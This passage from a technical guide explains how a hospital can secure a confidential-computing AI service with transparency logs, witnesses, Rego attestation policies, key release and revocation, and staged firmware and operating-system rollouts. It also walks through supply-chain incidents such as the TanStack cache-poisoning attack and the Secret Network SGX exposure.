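Each extra hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. Because $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ and $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a log with a million entries needs at most 20 hashes. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so the proof takes up

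$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

plus the signed root and the entry's position. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A server can easily send such a proof with its evidence, and the verifier can check it without contacting the log.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the hospital saved the root, $h_{0123}$, when the log had four entries. Now that the log has eight, the operator supplies $h_{4567}$, and the hospital hashes the two values together. If the result matches the new root, the operator hasn't deleted or altered any of the first four entries.

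### Split views and witnesses

A consistency proof covers only the history that the hospital has seen. A dishonest operator could create a split view by maintaining two trees, showing the hospital one that includes e208 and everyone else one without it. All the consistency proofs would still pass. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) also describes rollback, in which the operator presents an old but valid version of the log. A reader with no saved root and no other source can't detect a rollback.

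Customers can expose a split view by comparing signed roots, because two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. In practice, it is easier to rely on witnesses, independent parties that remember the last root they signed and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof.

The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. An honest witness follows only one version of the log. If customers accept a root signed by any $k$ of the same $n$ witnesses, the operator can maintain two versions only with the help of at least

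$$2k - n$$

dishonest ones. With two of three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. With four of five, the operator needs three, and the log can still keep going if one witness is offline. Requiring only half the signatures gives no protection, since the operator could show each half a different tree.

Another approach is to run the log inside a confidential VM, so that measured code prevents the operator from changing or rolling back its history. Shiina and colleagues point out that this protects each log separately, so an operator can start two logs that both pass attestation and write to one while showing users the other.

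In CORDE, an AI service must log any user data it sends outside its confidential VM. To prevent split views, the service fixes the log's public key at startup and reports it to users over an attested connection, and users check their records with that key. The hospital should likewise save the log's public key beforehand, as with Google's root certificate.

Someone also has to read the entries. The company can best notice a thief's release because it knows which releases it made. It should run a program that compares new entries with its release records and raises an alert if they differ.

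The hospital can give that program time to work by waiting before it accepts a new entry. Suppose the company checks the log every hour and needs up to six hours to investigate and warn its customers. A 24-hour wait, counted from when the hospital first saw the entry, would usually be long enough to stop the release before any patient data reaches it. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, so the hospital needs a way to make exceptions, for example with approval from two people.

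### When the client refuses unlogged software

If a client refuses software that isn't in the log, an attacker has to record a malicious release in the log before using it. Without that check, the log can only help people who look at it afterwards.

**Sigstore** issues short-lived signing certificates and records each signature in a public log called Rekor. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main source of Python libraries, chose Sigstore for its provenance records because developers don't have to keep a long-lived key. A PyPI record includes the repository, commit, workflow details and the date it entered Rekor, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

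PyPI projects that use the standard publishing workflow produce these records by default. But a customer can still install a file that has no record unless their installer or policy requires one.

**SCITT** (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the IETF's general architecture for such logs, and it became a proposed standard in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a log that can hold any signed statement about a product, such as a provenance record, an audit report or a notice that a release is unsafe. The log checks each statement against a registration policy, adds it, and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.

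The RFC says it is important for relying parties not to accept statements without a receipt from a log they trust, but each relying party has to enforce this itself. A company can also log only some of its statements. If it logs a release but not the warning that followed, the receipt for the release stays valid. The same statement can go into several logs, so a hospital can guard against one bad log by requiring receipts from two.

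If someone steals a SCITT log's signing key, the RFC allows the operator to roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. This would look like a rollback attack to a witness, so the operator has to announce it through another channel. The hospital should also replace its saved receipts.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts a request to the service only for servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. Apple therefore can't run a secret build on these requests unless it defeats the attestation or changes the device's software.

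However, Apple promises only to release each binary within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. A build logged on 1 March could start handling requests the same day, while researchers might have to wait until 30 May to examine it. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so for much of the system, researchers can't check that the binary matches its source.

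| Design | What the log contains | Does the client refuse unlogged software? |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore on PyPI | Signatures and the identities behind them | Only if the customer's installer or policy requires a record |
| SCITT | Signed statements of any kind | Only if the relying party follows the RFC's advice |
| Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of every production release | Yes |

Even with refusal, a provider could target one hospital by logging two releases and directing that hospital's requests to the second, since a log gives everyone the same list but not necessarily the same release. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding the user's identity from the system that assigns requests to servers. An outside company relays each request to hide the sender's network address, and the request carries a single-use credential that isn't tied to a user. A hospital with its own account and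 dedicated servers doesn't have this protection, so if it receives a different release from other customers, it should ask why.

For the service's expansion to Google Cloud, Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from roots of trust from at least two independent makers. This could help against the forged reports described in the section on processors, because a secret extracted from one maker's chip would no longer be enough on its own. Apple said in June 2026 that it would phase in the full protections over the summer preview.

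### Two attacks on build systems

In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with genuine provenance. The attack began with TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, where it affected 84 files across 42 packages. It then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral. SLSA describes how it worked:

1. The attackers proposed a code change to TanStack. A misconfigured workflow ran their code with the privileges of the trusted repository.
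2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow started, it loaded the files. They read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The resulting records named the correct repository, workflow and branch because the attack ran there. A hospital that checked every field against the expected values would have accepted the packages. An inclusion proof wouldn't have helped either, since it shows only that a record is in the log.

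The package registry's built-in provenance reaches L2, which doesn't require isolation between builds, although several reports said that the packages had valid L3 provenance. According to SLSA, a platform that met L3 would have blocked the poisoned cache and kept the build from accessing the signing identity. This is a good argument for requiring L3, though SLSA also notes that the misconfigured workflow is outside its scope and can lead to other attacks.

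Both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, which was a useful warning sign. Standard tools for verifying SLSA records don't check a run's outcome, but SLSA estimates that an alert on packages from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. This is why the hospital's table above includes `invocationId`, which can help it find the run. An attacker with more control over the build could make the run succeed, so the check is easy to add but doesn't replace isolation.

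An independent rebuild of the same commit on separate machines avoids the poisoned cache. If the project is reproducible, the clean file will differ from the malicious one.

An earlier attack, in December 2024, targeted Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library, and PyPI had to remove four versions. Sigstore's logs and the provenance records hadn't prevented the attack, but PyPI (2024) reports that staff and outside researchers used them during and after it to trace how malicious code had got into the package.

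The hospital can prepare for a similar investigation by keeping the provenance of every container it approves. When it learns that a library is malicious, it can search the saved dependency lists for that library's digest and remove the affected containers from the allow-list. A container missing from the search results may still be affected, because the lists can be incomplete.

### Logging changes to the policy

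These records all describe the software, but the attacker at the start of this section changed the hospital's own list. If the attacker adds e208 at nine in the morning and deletes it at five, an auditor who checks the list the next day will find nothing wrong.

SCITT requires every registration policy to be recorded in the log itself, and the log must apply the most recent one. The hospital's verifier could similarly refuse to load an appraisal policy without an inclusion proof, so that adding e208 would leave a permanent entry in a log. The hospital can log a signed hash instead of the policy itself, with a random value mixed in, as for the settings files in the previous section.

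Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) applies this idea to Keylime, an open-source attestation system for servers with a TPM (a security chip). Keylime normally discards the evidence after checking it. With durable attestation, it keeps the evidence and records signatures on each policy in Rekor. An auditor can later take the evidence from a given day, confirm which policy applied, and rerun the same verification code.

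The auditor can also apply a different policy to the old evidence. For example, after someone discloses a vulnerability, the hospital could find out when each server first and last ran the affected software.

Red Hat argues that the evidence doesn't need to go into the log, because the TPM signs it. Altering a record breaks the signature. Replacing a record with a copy of an older one leaves a repeated random number and a clock value out of sequence. But deleting a record leaves only a gap, which an auditor may not notice unless the checks followed a fixed schedule. Bicakci recommends putting the signed evidence in an append-only log as well, which would make a later deletion detectable.

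Durable attestation also depends on Keylime's registrar, the program that records which signing key belongs to which TPM. If an attacker compromises the registrar, evidence from a machine the attacker controls could pass as evidence from one of the hospital's servers. Logging the registrations lets the auditor work out which evidence to distrust, though it doesn't prevent the attack. In 2023, Red Hat described the feature as work in progress that would at first be an experimental option.

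## Writing the policy and releasing keys on its result

The hospital now has acceptable values for the processor, guest image, GPU and workload, and has to combine them into one decision. Suppose the inference server runs in a TDX VM with one H100 GPU. Intel Trust Authority verifies the evidence and returns a signed token with claims about the processor and, nested inside, NVIDIA's claims about the GPU. The hospital's key service releases the key to the patients' notes only if the token satisfies the hospital's policy.

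### A complete policy

The policy below is written in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. The claim names come from Intel's GPU attestation guide (2026), and the measurements are invented and shortened. The key service has already checked the token's signature, expiry time and nonce (a random number used once).

```rego
package hospital
import rego.v1

guests := {{"mrtd": "ab07", "rtmr0": "88b3", "rtmr1": "1d6a", "rtmr2": "f402"}}
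workloads := {"5be1"}
gpu_versions := {["535.104.05", "96.00.5E.00.01"]}

default accept := false
accept if {
  debug_off
  processor_current
  guest_approved
  workload_approved
  gpu_valid
}

debug_off if input.tdx.tdx_td_attributes_debug == false

processor_current if {
  input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
  n := input.tdx.tdx_collateral.tcbevaluationdatanumber
  is_number(n)
  n >= 21
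}

guest_approved if {
  t := input.tdx
  reported := {"mrtd": t.tdx_mrtd, "rtmr0": t.tdx_rtmr0,
               "rtmr1": t.tdx_rtmr1, "rtmr2": t.tdx_rtmr2}
  reported in guests
}

workload_approved if input.tdx.tdx_mrconfigid in workloads

gpu_valid if {
  input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
  count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 1
  every gpu in input.nvgpu.claim_details { gpu_ok(gpu) }
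}

gpu_ok(gpu) if {
  gpu.dbgstat == "disabled"
  gpu.secboot == true
  gpu.measres == "success"
  gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match"] == true
  gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-version-match"] == true
  gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified"] == true
  gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified"] == true
  gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain"]["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
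  gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain"]["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
  versions := [gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"], gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version"]]
  versions in gpu_versions
}
```

A rule holds only if every line inside its braces holds. The four guest measurements form a single entry, so a host can't mix parts of two approved images. `workloads` lists the approved container policy hashes. The VM reports the hash of its own policy in MRCONFIGID.

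The `count` line is needed because Rego treats "every GPU is valid" as true when the list of GPUs is empty. The `is_number` line is needed because Rego ranks any string above any number, so the string "5" would otherwise pass a minimum of 21.

Here is the policy's outcome on three sets of claims. Any claim not shown has an acceptable value.

| Claim | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | false | false | false |
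| TCB status | UpToDate | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| Guest measurements | Approved entry | Approved entry | Approved entry |
| MRCONFIGID | 5be1 | 5be1 | 5be1 |
| Overall GPU result | true | true | false |
| GPU `measres` | success | success | comparison-fail |
| Driver manifest matches version | true | true | false |
| `accept` | **true** | **false** | **false** |

Set B fails `processor_current`, and Set C fails `gpu_valid`. The operator can see this by evaluating the whole package instead of `accept` alone, because the output then lists the rules that held.

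Intel's sample token for a TDX VM with GPUs is a normal token with a passing GPU result, even though its status is OutOfDate and it lists six security advisories. A valid signature therefore shows that Intel's service examined the platform, but the relying party still has to check the claims. In another Intel sample, the failing GPU reports "comparison-fail", which is another reason to require "success".

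### Policy engines

Trustee, the verifier and key broker of Confidential Containers, uses two Rego policies. The attestation policy compares the evidence with reference values and produces ratings, which the resource policy uses to determine which secrets to release. A separate component stores the reference values, so an operator can approve a new hash without editing any rules. According to Confidential Containers, the attestation policy depends mainly on how the guest boots, so most users can keep the default.

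Veraison, another open-source verifier, also keeps its reference values outside the policy. *Remote Attestation in the Cloud With Veraison* (Raman, 2025) shows them as CoRIM entries. A plug-in for each platform does the basic appraisal, and a Rego policy can then adjust the ratings.

The appraisal engine in Intel's DCAP software puts the reference values inside a signed JSON policy. The engine can test for equality, apply masks and minimums, and compare values with lists. Each TDX measurement field holds only one value, so accepting two guest images takes two policies. Intel requires the relying party to audit which policies the engine used, because someone could have substituted a weaker one.

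| Engine | What its policy can express | Where the reference values are |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Any Rego condition, with different rules for each secret | In a separate reference value service |
| Veraison | Appraisal by platform plug-ins, adjusted in Rego | In CoRIM entries held by the verifier |
| Intel DCAP | Fixed comparisons on SGX and TDX fields, but none on GPUs | In the signed policy |
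| Intel Trust Authority | Rego conditions on processor and GPU claims together | In the policy, except for NVIDIA's manifests |

The DCAP engine can't run the hospital's whole policy because it doesn't appraise GPUs. The other three could in principle, provided the verifier has a plug-in for each device.

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that Trustee's and Veraison's plug-ins are native programs that parse data an attacker may have written, so a bug in one can compromise verification for every platform. *TrustMee* instead runs the verification code in a WebAssembly sandbox and adds the code's hash to the result. For SEV-SNP, this adds less than 3 milliseconds if the verifier's host program does the cryptographic work for the sandboxed code. The attester supplies or names that code, so the policy has to pin its hash or signer. Otherwise, an attacker could send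 code that approves everything.

### What an "affirming" result can leave out

Trustee and Veraison report their conclusions in a common format, the EAT Attestation Result (EAR). As Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, define it, each device has its own entry with an overall status and usually a trust vector, which rates up to eight aspects of the device. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, sort the ratings into four tiers:

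| Tier | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, −1 | The verifier makes no claim, doesn't understand the evidence, or malfunctioned |
| Affirming | 2 to 31, −2 to −32 | The verifier supports this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95, −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a problem |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127, −97 to −128 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

The overall status can't be better than the worst rating. However, a rating of "none" doesn't count against it in the published examples. Raman's result for an SEV-SNP VM looks like this:

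| Aspect | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 | The hardware and firmware are genuine |
| Runtime opacity | 2 | The host can't read the VM's memory |
| Executables | 0 | No claim about which code is running |
| The other five aspects | 0 | No claim |
| **Overall status** | **affirming** | |

A relying party that reads only the last row might release a key believing that the verifier had approved the guest's software. Raman's reference values include a SHA-384 digest, so the verifier may have compared the launch measurement with it, but the result doesn't show whether it did.

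The EAR draft has a similar example for Arm's confidential VMs, in which the VM's status is "affirming" although the verifier has rated only its identity. Fossati and colleagues explain that a platform's verifier may not know the workload's reference values, in which case the relying party usually has to complete the appraisal.

The hospital should therefore list the ratings it needs. For the processor's entry, the rule could be:

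```rego
accept if {
  cpu := input.submods.cpu0
  cpu.ear_status == "affirming"
  cpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.hardware == 2
  cpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.executables in {2, 3}
}
```

The policy needs a similar rule for the GPU's entry. The status checks in the Confidential Containers documentation read only `cpu0`, so a policy copied from them would ignore a failing GPU.

An executables rating of 3 covers approved code loaded during boot, and 2 also covers code loaded afterwards. The Confidential Containers documentation describes 2 as covering only code loaded during boot, so the hospital should check which value its attestation policy assigns. It should also avoid shortcuts such as `executables < 32`, which would accept 0 and the contraindicated value −97.

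### From evidence to a wrapped key

The VM starts without the key and obtains it in five steps:

1. **Evidence.** Software in the VM generates a key pair. It puts a hash of the public key and the verifier's nonce into the report that the processor signs. The private key never leaves the VM's memory.
2. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the report, compares its claims with the reference values and applies its policy.
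3. **Result.** The verifier signs a result that includes the VM's public key. Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds, which limits how long anyone can reuse it.
4. **Key-service condition.** The key service checks the result's signature and age, then tests the condition attached to the requested key. In the hospital's case, that is the Rego policy above.
5. **Wrapped key.** The service encrypts the data key with the VM's public key, and the VM decrypts it.

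The public key has to be in the evidence because the host carries the messages. If the key service encrypted its answer to any key that came with the request, the host could forward a genuine result together with its own public key and read the answer.

A key service can also keep the master key and release only what the VM needs, such as a single decrypted data key or the patient's decrypted note. The hospital then has a log entry for each use, but the service has to be available whenever the VM needs something decrypted.

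### Testing claims directly or through a verifier

AWS's Key Management Service can check a Nitro Enclave's evidence directly, by verifying AWS's signature and comparing the PCR values with conditions in the key's policy. Azure Key Vault instead checks a signed token from an attestation service named in the key's release policy. Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers in confidential VMs, also relies on a token from a verifier.

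| Service | What it tests | What the workload receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service with Nitro Enclaves | PCR values in the evidence | Data encrypted to the enclave's public key |
| Azure Key Vault | Claims in an attestation service's token | The key, encrypted to a key that the VM holds |
| Google Confidential Space | Claims about the image, container and VM in a token | Permission to use a key in Google's key service |
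| Trustee | Ratings and claims in an EAR | The requested secret |

Testing the evidence directly removes one party that the hospital would have to trust, but it creates more work. Suppose 30 departments have separate keys and the inference server has a new release every month. If the key policies contain the hashes, the hospital makes 360 edits a year. If every key instead requires the verifier's approval of the workload, the hospital makes only 12 edits a year to the verifier's list, but an attacker who can edit that list can obtain all 30 keys.

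A verifier is more practical for a server with a GPU, because something has to combine the processor's evidence with NVIDIA's result. For its most sensitive keys, the hospital can add the guest measurements to each key's own release condition. An attacker who edited the verifier's list still couldn't get those keys with an unapproved image. This doesn't protect against theft of the verifier's signing key, because the thief could write any measurement into a result.

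### Common faults and how to find them

| Fault | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The policy treats a missing claim as acceptable | `not input.tdx.tdx_td_attributes_debug` | Deleting the claim from a passing set changes nothing |
| A wildcard remains from testing | Trustee's `--allow-all` policy | A VM with an invented measurement gets the key |
| No rule checks the debug flag | The policy tests only measurements | A debug VM gets the key |
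| The policy accepts one component's hash for another | One shared list covers the kernel, container and weights | Swapping two approved hashes changes nothing |
| A sample policy is running in production | Intel's sample TDX policy | Any guest image passes |

The first fault arises because Rego's `not` is true when a value is missing as well as when it is false. This can also turn a harmless format change into a security problem. The current EAR draft calls the status `ear_status`, whereas Raman's example and the Confidential Containers documentation use `ear.status`. If the field's name changed, a rule that accepts anything `not` equal to "contraindicated" would accept every result, while a rule that requires "affirming" would reject every result, which someone would soon notice.

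Unfavourable default ratings also help, because they remain in place if no rule matches. The attestation policy in Red Hat's *Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean edition of its configuration guide, starts with ratings of 33 for executables (unrecognised code), 97 for hardware (unrecognised hardware) and 36 for configuration (missing configuration data).

Sample policies are risky because they look complete. In Intel's sample policy for a TDX guest, every measurement is commented out. The engine checks a guest field only if the policy includes it, so the sample tests the VM's attributes and nothing else about the guest. Intel's samples also spell one optional field two ways, `allow_dynamic_platform` and `allow_dynamic_plaform`. If the engine ignores names it doesn't recognise, the misspelled setting has no effect.

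Trustee's default resource policy releases secrets to any real confidential VM, whatever software it runs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes this default as denying clients without valid evidence, which is accurate but could give an operator too much confidence. The sample condition in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, `assertion.dbgstat == "enable"`, requires the debug image, whereas a production policy needs `"disabled-since-boot"`.

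An operator can find most of these faults by starting with a set of claims that the policy accepts and breaking one claim at a time. The hospital's policy reads 20 claims. Deleting each claim in turn, then giving each an unacceptable value instead, makes 40 tests, and the policy should reject the claims in all of them. It should also reject two more sets, one with an empty GPU list and one with an extra GPU. It must still accept the original set, because a policy that rejects everything would pass all the other tests.

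The operator should repeat a few tests on the running service. The service may keep using its built-in policy if it doesn't find the custom file under the expected name, and tests on the file alone wouldn't reveal that. Red Hat's Trustee guide once gave the attestation policy's name as `default.rego`, which Red Hat's *[Docs] Fix attestation policy CM in Trustee guides* corrects to `default_cpu.rego`.

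The service could also apply the wrong policy. According to Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee*, the attestation request contains an ID that selects the policies to evaluate. If the host can influence that request, it could choose a more lenient policy. The hospital's key service should therefore check the policy ID in the result. EAR has a field for this ID.

### Who may change the policy

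The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority, because everyone who relies on it can lose what they were protecting. The paper divides responsibility among three roles: a system operator runs the hardware, a verifier service runs the software, and a tenant, here the hospital, writes the policy. One organisation can fill several roles, but if the cloud provider runs the verifier and acts maliciously, the hospital may not be protected from the provider. The paper suggests using a separate or decentralised verifier, or closely auditing the provider's.

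The consortium also requires a tamper-evident history of policies, keys and decisions. The history has to show who approved or applied each change and which policy the verifier used for each decision. It needs the same confidentiality as the current policy, since old rules can help an attacker too.

The hospital can turn these requirements into separate duties. The engineer who proposes a hash shouldn't be able to approve it, and neither the proposer nor the approver should be able to delete the log. The same controls have to cover the conditions in the key service, because an administrator who can replace a key's condition with "always allow" can get the key released without changing the verifier's policy.

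The paper sets no rules for emergency changes. A sensible approach is to make tightening the policy easier than loosening it. One person on call should be able to remove a hash or raise a minimum version immediately, because the worst result is an outage. Adding a hash or lowering a minimum could expose patient data, so it should need two people, even at night. An emergency exception should expire automatically, and someone who wasn't involved should review it the next day. The hospital also needs a way to work without the AI service, or staff will be under pressure to approve any change that restores it.

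### Revoking access after release

Changing the policy affects only later key releases. Suppose a VM running build 81cd, which copies prompts to the operator's log, receives a data key at 9:00. The hospital discovers the problem at 14:00 and removes the build from its policy. This prevents further releases to that build, but the VM still has the key in memory, and stopping the VM won't help if someone has already copied the key out.

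The hospital then has to replace the key and everything that depended on it:

1. Remove the build from the verifier's list and from any key conditions that mention it.
2. Reject results issued before the change, or wait until they expire.
3. Search the release log for every key that went to the build, and stop the affected VMs.
4. Generate new data keys and release them only under the corrected policy.
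5. Re-encrypt the stored notes with the new keys, then delete the old copies and disable the old keys.
6. Replace any other secrets the VMs held, such as passwords, access tokens and certificates.

In step 4, the hospital has to re-encrypt the notes with new data keys. Key services commonly use a master key to encrypt the data keys, which encrypt the notes, and automatic rotation usually changes only the master key. The VM received a data key, so a stolen copy of it would still decrypt the notes after such a rotation.

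Re-encryption also can't protect notes that an attacker has already copied, because the old key still decrypts those copies. The hospital has to treat those notes as exposed. It can limit the damage beforehand by using a new data key every day and giving each VM only the keys it needs. A VM that received one day's key could then expose at most that day's notes.

The consortium requires the verifier's signing and encryption keys to be replaced after a suspected compromise. If someone has stolen the signing key, relying parties must stop accepting it, and the hospital should replace every data key released since the earliest possible date of the theft. The hospital can't use the release log to tell genuine results from forged ones, because both have valid signatures.

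## Updating firmware and operating systems across a fleet

A machine that installs a kernel or firmware update reports measurements that are new to the verifier, so the change can look just like tampering. To prevent outages, the allow-list has to include the new release before the first machine installs it and keep the old one until the last machine has replaced it.

Suppose a company runs a hospital's AI service on 1,000 of its own hosts, and the hospital's verifier decides which hosts may receive keys. The company rolls out firmware and operating system updates, but the hospital controls the list of reference values its verifier accepts, so they have to agree on when each will change.

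### The order of the steps

1. Obtain the new values and check them against a signed manifest, a rebuild or a provenance record.
2. Add them to the allow-list beside the old ones, and confirm that every verifier has loaded the new list.
3. Update a few machines, including at least one of each hardware type. Each should report the expected values, receive its keys and unlock its disk after a restart.
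4. Widen the rollout in batches.
5. Count the machines that still report the old version, and look for any that have stopped reporting.
6. Remove the old values from the list.
7. Block rollback on the machines themselves, for instance by committing new AMD firmware.

In step 5, a spare host that has been off for a month will come back with old firmware. It needs a way to install the update without first receiving any keys.

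Steps 6 and 7 protect against different things. Keylime's *Attestation Security* points out that an attacker can replace a bootloader with an old, vulnerable one, which Secure Boot will accept because an authorised vendor signed it. Revoking the vendor's signing key is difficult because many other systems would stop booting. The documentation therefore recommends that the verifier compare the bootloader's hash with those of current releases. A machine with an old bootloader can still start, but it won't get the hospital's keys.

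| Step | If it happens too early | If it happens too late |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new values | Hosts may run a release that nobody has checked | Updated hosts fail appraisal |
| Widen the rollout | A faulty release reaches many hosts | Hosts stay vulnerable for longer |
| Remove the old values | Hosts waiting for the update fail appraisal | A host can go back to the vulnerable version and still pass |
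| Block rollback on the machines | The company can't undo a faulty update | An attacker can still start the old version, though without keys if step 6 is complete |

### A rollout at 50 hosts a day

At 50 hosts a day, the rollout takes $1{,}000 \div 50 = 20$ days, and the list has to accept both versions throughout. After $t$ days, the number of hosts still on the old version is

$$1{,}000 - 50t$$

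These are the hosts that the hospital would exclude by removing the old values early:

| Old values removed after | Hosts updated | Hosts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 250 | 750 |
| 10 days | 500 | 500 |
| 15 days | 750 | 250 |
| 20 days | 1,000 | 0 |

A delay in step 2 is just as disruptive. If the hospital adds the new values two days after the rollout begins, the first 100 hosts to update will be locked out.

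The vulnerable version stays acceptable for more than 20 days, because the period is counted from when the vendor publishes the fix. If checking the reference values and testing them on spare hosts takes five days, the total is 25 days.

The average host gets the fix after 10.5 days, but the list accepts the old version for all 20 days of the rollout. During that time, someone could return an updated host to the old version unnoticed. The verifier can prevent this by recording the newest version each host has reported and refusing anything older from the same host. It needs a reliable identity for each host, such as the processor's identifier. This rule doesn't stop a dishonest company from moving the hospital's VM to a host still waiting for its update.

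### When attackers are already using the flaw

A 25-day wait is too long if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Suppose the company can update 200 hosts a day in an emergency, and the service can run on 400 hosts if staff use it only for urgent work. After one day of preparation and two days of updates, 400 hosts have the fix. The hospital can then remove the old values, so it stops accepting the vulnerable version three days after publication instead of 25. The other 600 hosts return to service as they are updated over the next three days.

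The company should still check the signature and test the update on a few hosts, even if the test lasts only an hour. An attacker could use a fake emergency fix to get malicious firmware installed quickly, and a genuine but faulty fix could disable 200 hosts in a day.

If no fix exists yet, the hospital can at least stop admitting new hosts. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (sgx.fail), a website about research on SGX attacks, describes how this worked for Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private transactions in SGX enclaves. Every node's enclave held the same master key, so an attacker needed to break only one node.

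| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August | Researchers disclose a processor flaw that can expose an enclave's secrets |
| 1 October | The sgx.fail researchers confirm that Secret Network is vulnerable and begin notifying its developers |
| 4 October | The developers block all new nodes |
| 2 November | They admit new nodes on a list of processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November | Intel's TCB recovery lets verifiers recognise patched machines, so affected types can return |

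For 56 days after the disclosure, anyone could buy an inexpensive vulnerable PC, join the network and receive the master key in encrypted form. They could extract the key later without contacting the network again, so the freeze didn't protect against machines that had already joined. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, though that estimate leaves out attackers who had hidden their preparations.

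sgx.fail suggests that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically as soon as someone discloses a serious flaw. This would suit the hospital too, because existing hosts keep running and the main cost is that the service can't grow for a while. But the hospital would also have to replace any keys that vulnerable hosts already held, as after any bad key release.

### Fixes that arrive on different dates

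The 20-day plan assumes every host can install the fix on the first day. Processor fixes often come inside a BIOS update, which each board maker must prepare and test for its own products. sgx.fail surveyed six common SGX vulnerabilities and found that vendors took almost two months after disclosure to release BIOS updates. Some products had the fix before disclosure, while others got it several months later or never.

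The survey dates from 2022 and covers popular vendors' devices, so it is a rough guide to a modern server fleet. An operator can get a better figure from its own records by comparing the disclosure date with the date each board model's BIOS update appeared.

Here is how such delays could affect the company's 1,000 hosts, again at 50 a day:

| Group | Hosts | Fix available | Group finished |
|---|---|---|---|
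| Board maker A | 600 | Day 0 | Day 12 |
| Board maker B | 300 | Day 60 | Day 66 |
| Older generation | 100 | Day 150 | Day 152 |

If the hospital removed all the old values on day 20, it would exclude 400 hosts that had no fix to install. If it waited for the last group, it would accept vulnerable firmware from maker A's hosts for 140 days after they had all been updated. It should therefore set a separate end date for each group. This is easy with exact hashes, since each board's firmware usually has its own hash, but a policy that uses version numbers needs a minimum version for each group.

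Each firmware branch needs its own minimum version. Suppose a maker releases the fix for a flaw as version 2.4.7 on its older branch and version 3.1.2 on its newer one. A single minimum of 2.4.7 would accept 3.1.1, which has a higher number but lacks the fix.

The verifier must also determine a host's group without relying on the host's own claim. Otherwise, an attacker could label one of maker A's machines as an older model and get a later deadline. Keylime suggests an inventory that maps each machine to the key that signs its evidence. The inventory can also record the board model and firmware branch.

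For the older generation, the hospital should choose a final date even if the maker hasn't promised a fix. CyberLink, which makes the Blu-ray player PowerDVD, kept accepting out-of-date SGX machines because it couldn't expect customers to update their BIOS. The sgx.fail researchers used a known flaw to extract the attestation keys from one such machine. They could then impersonate a genuine enclave, and CyberLink's service gave them the keys that protect the discs.

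### Operating systems measured file by file

A firmware update changes a few measurements, but an ordinary operating-system update can change thousands. *SLEUTH* (2018), a study of attack detection, recorded four security updates on Ubuntu servers over a few days, along with an upgrade of 110 packages on another server. Together, these updates changed several thousand programs and scripts.

This matters for hosts that use Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) to log file hashes. Keylime, the attestation system from the section on transparency logs, compares those hashes with an allow-list. *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, from an older version of Keylime's documentation, states that a machine enters a failed state if a measured file is not on the list. If a server installs security updates overnight and the list isn't updated until morning, the server fails attestation in between.

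*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of Keylime. According to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), the case study's experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates make attestation fail on honest machines and revealed five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade detection.

Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, described experiments with Keylime in a simulated deployment on a Linux mailing list. They are probably from the same project, since Ruffin's co-authors include a professor at that university. His messages list several gaps, which likely overlap with the five vulnerabilities:

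| Gap | How an attacker can use it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keylime's policy ignores some directories | Run a program there | Keep the list of ignored paths short |
| IMA's own rules skip some file systems | Run a program from one of them | Forbid running programs from those file systems |
| IMA doesn't measure a file again after a move within the same file system | Run it once in an ignored directory, then move it elsewhere | Restart machines regularly |
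| A restored old version produces no new log entry | Put the vulnerable program back after an update | Restart after each update |
| IMA measures only the interpreter when someone passes it a script | Run a malicious script through an approved interpreter | Use interpreters that ask the kernel to check scripts, which Linux has supported since 6.14 |

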